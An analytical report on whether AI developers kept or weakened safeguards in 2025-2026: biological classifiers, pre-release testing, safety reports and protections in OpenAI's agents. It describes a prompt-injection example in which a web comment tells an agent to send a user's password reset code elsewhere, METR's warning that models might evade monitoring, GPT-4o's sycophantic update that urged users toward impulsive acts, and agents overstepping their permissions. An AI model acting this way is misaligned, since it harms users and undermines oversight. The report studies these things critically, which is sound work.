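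An honest company's report that it met its safeguard standard can be weaker evidence than an independent auditor's approval, because the company may be more likely to overlook its own failures. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has met its standard. Companies that met the standard report success 95 percent of the time, and companies that missed it report success in good faith 70 percent of the time. A report of success should then raise the outsider's estimate to only 58 percent. If an independent auditor would approve 95 percent of the companies that met the standard but only 20 percent of those that missed it, the auditor's approval would raise the estimate from 50 to 83 percent.

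Companies judge their own work on smaller matters too. In July 2026 Anthropic declared that a framework it had published fulfilled one of the policy goals in its safety roadmap. It may well have been right, but it had also set the goal and done the work.

An outside audit would help most if it examined the safeguards as well as the paperwork. The yearly review in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered only the paperwork. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports and giving them access, which could allow a more thorough check. However, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of the company's own safety tests for any of the nine leading models in its index. Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028, but auditors will have trouble finding violations if the framework they check against is vague.

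### Could outsiders check the promises of 2025?

The fifth test of a promise is whether outsiders can check that it was kept. They can confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI have deployment safeguards. They can only partly check whether those safeguards work, because both companies published enough figures for critics to find weaknesses and OpenAI let a government body attack its defences. Google published too little about its safeguards for outsiders to judge them in the same way, and xAI published its report after its model was on sale. Critics could test Meta's Llama 4 themselves, but only after its release.

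Outsiders could not verify how well any company protected its model weights, even where Anthropic described its controls in detail. They also could not confirm that any company's safeguards met the promised standard, because the companies had kept that decision for themselves. The problem was mostly that the promises were weak, not that the companies broke them. Anthropic and OpenAI published much of what they had said they would, but they had never promised enough information for outsiders to judge the safeguards independently.

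## Which safeguards gave way, and were they the ones that protect outsiders?

Most of the safeguards developers weakened in 2025 protected outsiders, as the prediction implies. But developers strengthened the biological classifiers, which do almost nothing for paying customers, and one of the year's best-known safety failures affected ChatGPT's own users. In 2026 OpenAI also loosened several protections for users of its agents but kept its biological safeguards.

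### The cut in OpenAI's testing time

Testing for biological or cyber dangers mainly protects outsiders, and every extra week of it can delay a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

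When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred it to the new Preparedness Framework. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He was partly right. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and many releases in 2025 were updates to earlier models, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered much more than a week in 2023. But automation does little to speed up trials with human participants or experts' search for new ways around a safeguard, which takes time.

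Short tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR, which tested o3 and o4-mini before release, wrote that it had tested them "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR was testing how well the models worked as agents, but a rushed biological test would have the same problem. OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold five days after the Financial Times story. Cutting the testing time can therefore weaken an if-then commitment without changing its text.

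In 2026 OpenAI accepted a much longer delay for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

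This protection for outsiders was burdensome, and OpenAI kept it during a close race. However, two circumstances were different from those in biology in 2025. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so the danger was no longer hypothetical, and its framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level.

More time would not solve every problem with testing. In June 2026 OpenAI told METR about internal incidents while METR was reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading OpenAI model before Astra. METR (2026) warned that future models might appear better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring. Ruling that out would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

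### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 April 2025, three days after the story about testing time, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming.

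OpenAI may not have broken a promise by releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The White House commitment on safety reports covered only major advances, and GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3, which OpenAI released with a system card two days later. For the same reason, GPT-4.1 probably posed no new biological danger. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as "frontier", and outsiders could not check that decision without test results.

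Some results appeared in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 out of 1 on StrongReject, a test that uses known jailbreaks, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks. Businesses had been using the model since April and might have wanted to know about the weaker result, so the missing report affected some customers as well as the public. OpenAI still said that GPT-4.1 did not need a full report, but it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often (Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

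### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

The clearest failure of a customer protection came ten days later. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

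The cause lay in OpenAI's training process, in which a model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early conclusion was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

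OpenAI had a chance to stop the update when some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off". But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' feedback and released the update, which it later admitted was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

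OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI had no equivalent check on whether the model flattered its ordinary users. In this respect, its process protected outsiders better than it protected customers, which is close to the opposite of the prediction.

The economic argument for customer protections depends on buyers being able to recognise a harmful product. But a flattering answer can feel like a good one, and users' approval was part of the cause of the sycophancy in this case. Users' reactions helped OpenAI recognise the problem after the full release, but this case was extreme, and users may never notice milder flattery. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and had no easy fix.

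It is less clear that competition caused the failure. OpenAI's explanation does not mention rivals, and a company without rivals might also train its model on users' approval. The episode counts against the claim that customer protections are safer, but it provides little evidence about how competition affects them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its launch, even when user trials looked good. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. These tests do not directly measure flattery, but they cover some of the harm that made flattery dangerous.

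### User and biological protections in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent allows a closer comparison because OpenAI designed its protections for users and for outsiders at the same time. The main threat to users is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent mistakes them for the user's. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to check their calendar and emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. During the search, the agent might read a malicious comment with instructions to take a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another website.

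OpenAI launched the agent with these protections for users, besides training it to ignore such instructions and monitoring it for attacks:

- The agent asked for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took similar steps.
- In "Watch Mode", which applied to sensitive sites such as email and banking, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
- The agent's terminal, where it ran code, could download little more than images and certain datasets.
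- OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not use the agent to steal information from it.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it might revisit Watch Mode, the network limits and the decision to turn off memory. It did not say this about the biological monitors.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and in 91 percent of all relevant cases, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. But in some ways the model was easier to exploit than the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. It resisted 67 percent of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75 percent for Operator. It also refused 89 percent of risky financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98 percent. On biology, by contrast, its training led it to answer safely more often than o4-mini. The full product also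 had monitors and other defences around the model, so it may still have been safer than Operator. Even so, these results give no sign that OpenAI put its customers first.

In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security described prompt injection as a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the admission. He doubted that safety measures of this kind could solve the problem, because a determined attacker will find any remaining gap, and in his field stopping 99 percent of attacks is not enough.

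OpenAI nevertheless gave its agents more freedom. In its Atlas browser, OpenAI let the agent act on sites where the user was already logged in and required supervision only on specific sensitive sites, such as bank sites. In 2026 it replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work. The new product's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, was at first more restricted than the old agent, because OpenAI told users to keep to public sites that did not require a login or payment.

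That changed on 25 August 2026, when OpenAI let the cloud browser work on sites that require a login. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI had recently ruled this out in its documentation. The company advertised in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users could now "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". The browser could also stay logged in for later tasks.

OpenAI added some protections at the same time. A separate model checks login pages for signs of phishing, and the model doing the task never sees the user's password. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new site. Users can turn that off, though OpenAI advises against it, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI still promises that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation before the browser makes a booking or a payment.

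In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and use memory. These were the main changes since ChatGPT agent:

| Protection in ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Whom it protects | In OpenAI's newer agents, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before important actions | Users | OpenAI kept it as the default |
| Watch Mode on sensitive sites | Users | The cloud browser can continue on logged-in sites after the user leaves |
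| Memory turned off | Users | Dots use memory |
| Limits on the terminal's network access | Users | Unclear |
| Refusals and monitors for biology | Outsiders | OpenAI kept them and applied them to dots |

Even the confirmation requirement became more flexible for some business customers. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent needs a person's approval by default before it changes anything, but whoever builds the agent can change that setting.

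So within this one product line, OpenAI relaxed protections for its users and kept the main protections for outsiders. Many users may have welcomed the change, as customers do not necessarily reward a company for protections they find a nuisance. In September OpenAI changed the default for new users of its health feature so that ChatGPT could use their health data without asking permission each time, saying that more than 70 percent of the feature's users had already chosen this setting.

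The newer models are also harder to trick, so less supervision does not necessarily mean more danger. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 known prompt injections and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of dots, none of 16,600 malicious emails succeeded.

But OpenAI opened the cloud browser to logged-in sites nine days before it released Astra, so it probably made that change with a weaker model. Supervision also guards against an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks and changed their permissions along the way. The dots overstepped those permissions in 8.6 percent of cases with five tasks in between and in 19.7 percent with ten. None of these violations was severe.

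In deliberately difficult office tasks, telling the model when it had to ask for approval cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3 percent for Astra. If models keep improving this way, OpenAI will have a better argument for relaxing the confirmations too.

### Eleven safeguards compared

The table below covers the main safeguards for which there is public evidence. The burden listed for each is a rough judgment based on what the safeguard requires, such as a delay or a less convenient product.

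| Safeguard | Whom it protects | What it costs the developer | What happened in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological classifiers | Outsiders | Computing; some wrongly blocked users | Anthropic and OpenAI added or strengthened them; xAI apparently added filters after launch | Anthropic and OpenAI kept them |
| Weight security against insiders | Outsiders and the developer | Slower work for staff | Anthropic narrowed its standard | OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and tightened access |
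| Time for testing before release | Mostly outsiders | Later launches | OpenAI reportedly cut it from months to days | OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen cyber safeguards |
| Prompt safety reports | Mostly outsiders | Staff time; possibly a short delay | Google and xAI published late; OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | OpenAI published Astra's on launch day |
| Promise to pause | Outsiders | Potentially years of lost progress | Anthropic kept it in its policy | Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise; OpenAI briefly paused some training |
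| Tracking of mass persuasion | Outsiders | Testing; possible limits on releases | OpenAI removed it from its framework | OpenAI covered a similar risk in a framework for legal compliance |
| Access for outside testers | Outsiders | Staff time; embarrassing findings | Mixed: METR had little time with o3, but the UK institute tested ChatGPT agent in depth | OpenAI shared internal incidents with METR |
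| Defences against malicious web pages | Agent users | Research and computing | OpenAI added several, though some scores fell below Operator's | Test results improved greatly |
| Supervised browsing and limits on memory | Agent users | A much less convenient product | OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with them | OpenAI relaxed them |
| Confirmation before important actions | Agent users | Brief interruptions | OpenAI used it in ChatGPT agent | OpenAI kept it as the default |
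| Protection against flattering or harmful advice | Chatbot users | Possibly lower ratings from users | It failed in GPT-4o; OpenAI withdrew the update | OpenAI reported better results on mental health |

In 2025, developers weakened four of the seven protections for outsiders: insider security, testing time, prompt reports and the tracking of persuasion. Of the four protections for users, only the one against flattery failed. This split fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because five failures spread at random across the eleven safeguards would include at least four protections for outsiders about 35 percent of the time. Adding the failures of 2026 brings the totals to five of the seven protections for outsiders and two of the four for users, which is no more convincing.

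Small changes in classification also change the result. Testing before release protects users too, since it may reveal unreliable answers or privacy problems. If it counts as a protection for users, developers weakened three of six protections for outsiders and two of five for users, which is almost no difference. One could also argue that the GPT-4o update was a training mistake and does not belong in a list of safeguards that gave way under pressure. Without it, developers weakened four of seven protections for outsiders and none of three for users, which fits the prediction much better.

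The cases are not independent either. News of the shorter testing, the GPT-4.1 release, the removal of persuasion and the GPT-4o update all involved OpenAI and came within about two weeks. They may reflect OpenAI's circumstances that spring more than competition in general. The table can include only failures that somebody disclosed or noticed, so it probably misses some failures in safety work that outsiders cannot see.

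### Do cost and visibility explain more?

Inconvenience to users explains the changes to ChatGPT agent better than whom the safeguards protected. Watch Mode and the confirmations both protected the agent's users, but OpenAI relaxed the supervision that Watch Mode required and kept the confirmations. Someone who has to watch an agent work saves little time by using it, while confirming a payment takes a few seconds. OpenAI's advertising for the cloud browser supports the view that supervision was the greater inconvenience, since the main attraction was being able to step away.

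For the other safeguards, the burden on developers explains fairly well which ones gave way. Long testing periods and the promise to pause were both heavy burdens, and both gave way by early 2026, but there are important exceptions. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, although one would have taken little work if it had already done the tests. It also stopped tracking persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), though tracking it was probably a small burden compared with delaying a launch. The delay to Astra is an exception in the other direction, because it was a heavy burden and OpenAI accepted it.

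How visible a safeguard was explains less about whether it failed. Testing time and insider security were mostly hidden, and both weakened. But visible safeguards failed too. GPT-4.1 had no system card, and OpenAI announced the end of constant supervision as a new feature. Defences against prompt injection improved, even though they are largely hidden from users.

Visibility seems to matter more for how quickly a company corrects a failure. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update three days after it reached all users. Google took about five weeks to publish the missing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while reporters and campaigners were asking for them. After Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard, it did not revise the standard again for nine months. Users could notice the flattery themselves and complain, but outsiders could not see how well Anthropic protected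 its model weights.

Customers may also reward a company for protecting outsiders if the decision is public enough. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, but Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. About a week earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to pause, which apparently did not put off the new users, if they had heard of it.

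The simple prediction therefore gets the direction right for much of the safety work before a launch, including testing, reporting and security. It is wrong about the biological classifiers, the GPT-4o update and the later changes to OpenAI's agents. A better rule for this period is that developers give up protections that delay a launch or make a product much less useful, whoever benefits from them. That rule comes from the same eleven cases, so it needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

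## Why did the biological safeguards hold, and did they last?

Anthropic and OpenAI still had their biological safeguards in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's most capable models blocked far more biology than Claude Opus 4 had. The safeguards most likely held because they inconvenienced few customers and both companies had been preparing them for months. Rivals' example may have affected the timing. The new laws came too late to explain the companies' choices in mid-2025, but they now make the safeguards harder to drop. For almost a year, though, Anthropic did not run its biological classifiers on its contractors' chats, which was a serious lapse.

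### What the classifiers cost

The best early figures come from the January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. Their improved classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. They also made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, or about one request in 260. The paper presented both increases as small enough for a commercial product.

A year later, some of the same researchers were less positive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that these drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. That seems right for a company short of chips that would need almost a quarter more computing power to serve the same customers. The classifiers on Opus 4 may have needed less, since Anthropic had made them smaller, but they probably still used a significant amount.

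Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a stronger classifier that read each answer together with the question. This made coded answers easier to catch but increased the classifiers' computation by about half. They then added a first check that needs very little computation because it reuses calculations the main model makes anyway while it writes. Only suspicious conversations go on to the stronger classifier. The final system used a fortieth of the computation of the stronger version and flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. If the original classifiers added 24 percent to the computation needed to run the model, the new system would add about 1 percent. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the test questions.

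When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It published no figures for this, and it was contrasting ASL-3 with the more expensive safeguards that it no longer promised to build alone. But the falling cost of the classifiers supports the claim.

Two of Anthropic's decisions helped to keep the cost down. First, it made the classifiers narrow. Jared Kaplan said at the launch of Opus 4 that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Second, it kept improving the classifiers, which Anthropic says it did because its policy required a defence that worked under ASL-3. Low cost is a good explanation of why the safeguards lasted, but a weaker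 one of why Anthropic built them, since most of the savings came later.

### The biologists who were refused

The average refusal rate does not show how heavily refusals burden biologists. If one request in 500 came from a professional biologist and a classifier blocked a quarter of those requests, it would block only 0.05 percent of all traffic, but biologists would find the product close to useless.

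Tests from 2026 suggest that safeguards can block legitimate biology work while missing concealed hazards. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, which acted before the model began to reason about the task.

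*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar problem in work meant to improve safety, in which models judged whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83 percent of the toxins, but also with 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 was more selective, declining 76 percent of the toxins and 7 percent of the harmless sequences. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. A refusal here doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard.

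OpenAI's users have had the same trouble. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher describes leaving the coding agent Codex to work overnight before a deadline, but a biology filter stopped it. The researcher had reported much the same problem about a year earlier. One complaint can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that a safeguard can make a customer lose a night's work.

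These burdens fall on a small group, so a developer can accept them more easily than a delay that affects every customer. That may change as both companies try to sell more to laboratories and drug developers.

### Was it a race to the top?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. In its February 2026 announcement, it judged that this had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and some companies later added biological classifiers similar to Anthropic's. The announcement doesn't name those companies or give evidence that they were following Anthropic's example.

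OpenAI, Google and apparently xAI all put stronger biological safeguards in place within about ten weeks of the launch of Opus 4. This timing fits the idea that the companies influenced one another, but it would also make sense if they had ignored one another, because their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time.

OpenAI also started too early to have copied the launch of Opus 4. It had already put a biological monitor on o3 in April, so the eight weeks between Anthropic activating its safeguards and OpenAI activating its own are a poor measure of how long OpenAI took to prepare.

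Anthropic's example could have influenced when OpenAI applied its High threshold. In April, OpenAI placed o3 below High on evidence similar to what it had for GPT-5 in August. Between those dates, Anthropic released a leading model with stronger safeguards. That made it harder for OpenAI to explain why a comparable model needed weaker ones, and it reduced the risk that OpenAI would be the only company inconveniencing its customers. However, OpenAI had improved its safeguards between April and July, which explains the change just as well.

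xAI provides a better test of the race to the top than Meta or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models could not use these safeguards effectively. If Anthropic's example had been enough, xAI would have launched Grok 4 with biological filters seven weeks after Opus 4. It seems to have added them only after the launch, by which time an outside tester had criticised the model. A weaker version of the argument fits better: once one company has a visible safeguard, critics can ask why its rivals don't.

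### Laws that came too late for 2025

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers, but none requires a biological classifier or specifies how capable a model must be before its developer has to use one.

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents. Those risks include giving expert-level help with biological weapons.
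- New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety frameworks and incident reports.
- The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess and reduce several severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and report to the EU's AI Office.

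| Rules | Final text or signature | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | AI Act duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | 2027 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act can't have directly caused decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made between May and August 2025. The companies may have wanted to influence the bills or prepare for them, but neither bill was certain to become law.

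The EU rules are a more plausible explanation, because the companies had known since 2024 when the AI Act's duties would begin. But the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began on 2 August 2025, including Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days too late to qualify for this extra time, but it had already adopted its biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent.

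Ordinary liability law applied in mid-2025 and may have encouraged both companies to act, but it applied equally to o3 in April, when OpenAI did not invoke its threshold. There is no public evidence that legal advice determined either company's decision.

The laws probably matter more for keeping the safeguards in place than for getting them adopted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and EU rules, repeats the biological threshold from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

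In the same document, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But it gives this as an example of past practice, which is not clearly a promise to do so again. OpenAI can also revise the document. A California regulator could hold the company to what it published, but would find this harder if OpenAI had changed the text first.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in March 2026 that the race might not have escalated if AI companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The timing supports part of his complaint, since a law in force by early 2025 could have settled whether o3 needed stronger safeguards.

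### Why the uncertainty has lasted

Both companies acted without proof that a model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-5. Anthropic's policy required it to apply safeguards when in doubt, while OpenAI had a choice. OpenAI had faced similar doubt about o3 and chose differently, so uncertainty alone can't explain its decision in July.

The evidence so far has not shown that the safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, which can test hands-on skills that written exercises miss. In February 2026 it reported that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because developers release stronger models before such a study is finished. Even a reassuring result would therefore not be enough to rule out the risk from newer models.

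The quick tests now show little about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives scores of 81 and 87 percent on two virology tasks. Opus 4 had already done about as well on one task of this kind in May 2025. Mythos 5.1 also scored 58 percent on SecureBio's practical virology test, far above the experts' average. These results neither rule out the danger nor prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic therefore still treats the lower threshold as crossed, though it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident.

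Anthropic's newer trials mostly test whether a model can replace one of the world's leading specialists, which is the criterion for its higher weapons threshold. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates worked in teams with AI specialists for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease, a safer stand-in for weapons work. Two teams included experts in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists.

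The graders could not reliably tell the generalist teams from the specialist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. This suggests Mythos 5.1 made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. But all the teams used AI, so the exercise didn't measure how much it improved their results.

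Expert biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 were less impressed, giving it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models the top score. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. People who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch such mistakes, so a novice would probably get less out of the model than its test scores suggest.

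Later results show steady improvement in the models' ability to help with biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings for the November model, Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

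Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a fair criticism, because a company that doesn't decide in advance what result would count can keep treating each improvement as too small to matter.

### How the safeguards changed in 2026

Anthropic faced a harder choice with Claude Fable 5 than it had with Opus 4. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but was much less confident than it had been about earlier models.

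Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects such a question, the weaker Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

The broad block is better evidence of commitment than the narrow classifiers of 2025 because it plainly hurt customers. Anthropic launched a model that professional biologists could hardly use, even though it calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. But restricting biologists also let Anthropic protect outsiders without delaying the launch.

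On 7 August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology questions that went to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now explain a laboratory result or help a student. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

The change seems to have reduced false alarms more than it weakened protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use requests. But it gave no figure for how many of these requests the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up for convenience.

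Anthropic kept these protections while competing harder on price. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) acknowledges customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and estimates that the new model costs 25 percent less for typical work. Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic lowered the price again in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes strong biological safeguards on the public version.

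Researchers who need more access can apply to an Anthropic programme that checks who they are and gives them looser safeguards. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November, and OpenAI has a similar one. These programmes make the safeguards easier to sustain commercially, because a biologist who meets a refusal can apply for access instead of leaving. They also make public safety depend more on how well the companies vet applicants.

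There is some evidence that Anthropic enforces its rules. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, describes one case in which a scientist used American servers to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it. The scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity.

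Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers it caught meant harm. It closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. Monitoring can reveal such a pattern when a single question would not. The case also shows a limit of the 2025 promises, which focused on people with basic training. These users were professional scientists, who could make better use of a model's help and had ordinary reasons to ask for it.

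The most damaging disclosure was that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports this gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

Anthropic can identify a contractor more easily than an anonymous customer, so the danger was probably smaller than if the same number of public chats had gone unchecked. But 133 million conversations is too many to dismiss as a technicality. The gap also changes the answer to the fourth test of a kept promise, whether the safeguards covered every way of reaching the model. Anthropic's classifiers covered the products it sold, but for 11 months they did not cover a large group of other users.

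The public learned about the gap four months after it closed, and only because Anthropic reported it, which is a point in favour of the Risk Reports. An outside reviewer might have asked about contractors sooner, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

### What would reveal the effect of competition

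The safeguards survived a year of strong competition, which is evidence against the idea that competition inevitably weakens them. But that year the classifiers also became cheaper, SB 53 took effect and the models became more dangerous. Each change gave the companies another reason to keep the safeguards, so we can't tell from their survival how strong the pressure from rivals was.

The companies already hold some of the missing evidence. OpenAI could check its records for when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability, and whether the people who decided were discussing Anthropic's launch, their own test results or the readiness of their safeguards. Anthropic could compare how much biologists and other customers used Fable 5 before and after 7 August. If use by biologists rose sharply and other use did not, the difference would give a rough measure of how much use by biologists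 the broader block had prevented.

A conclusive laboratory trial would help test whether companies kept their safeguards because they were unsure how dangerous the models were. If the trial showed that a current model gave novices little help, and a company still kept its safeguards, uncertainty could not be the main reason.

The safeguards have not yet faced the most direct test of competitive pressure, in which a leading developer removes its biological filters and begins to win customers from the others. No leading developer is publicly known to have done this with a model it treats as dangerous. If one did, and Anthropic or OpenAI then loosened its own filters while the law, the cost and the test results stayed the same, competition would be the most likely cause.
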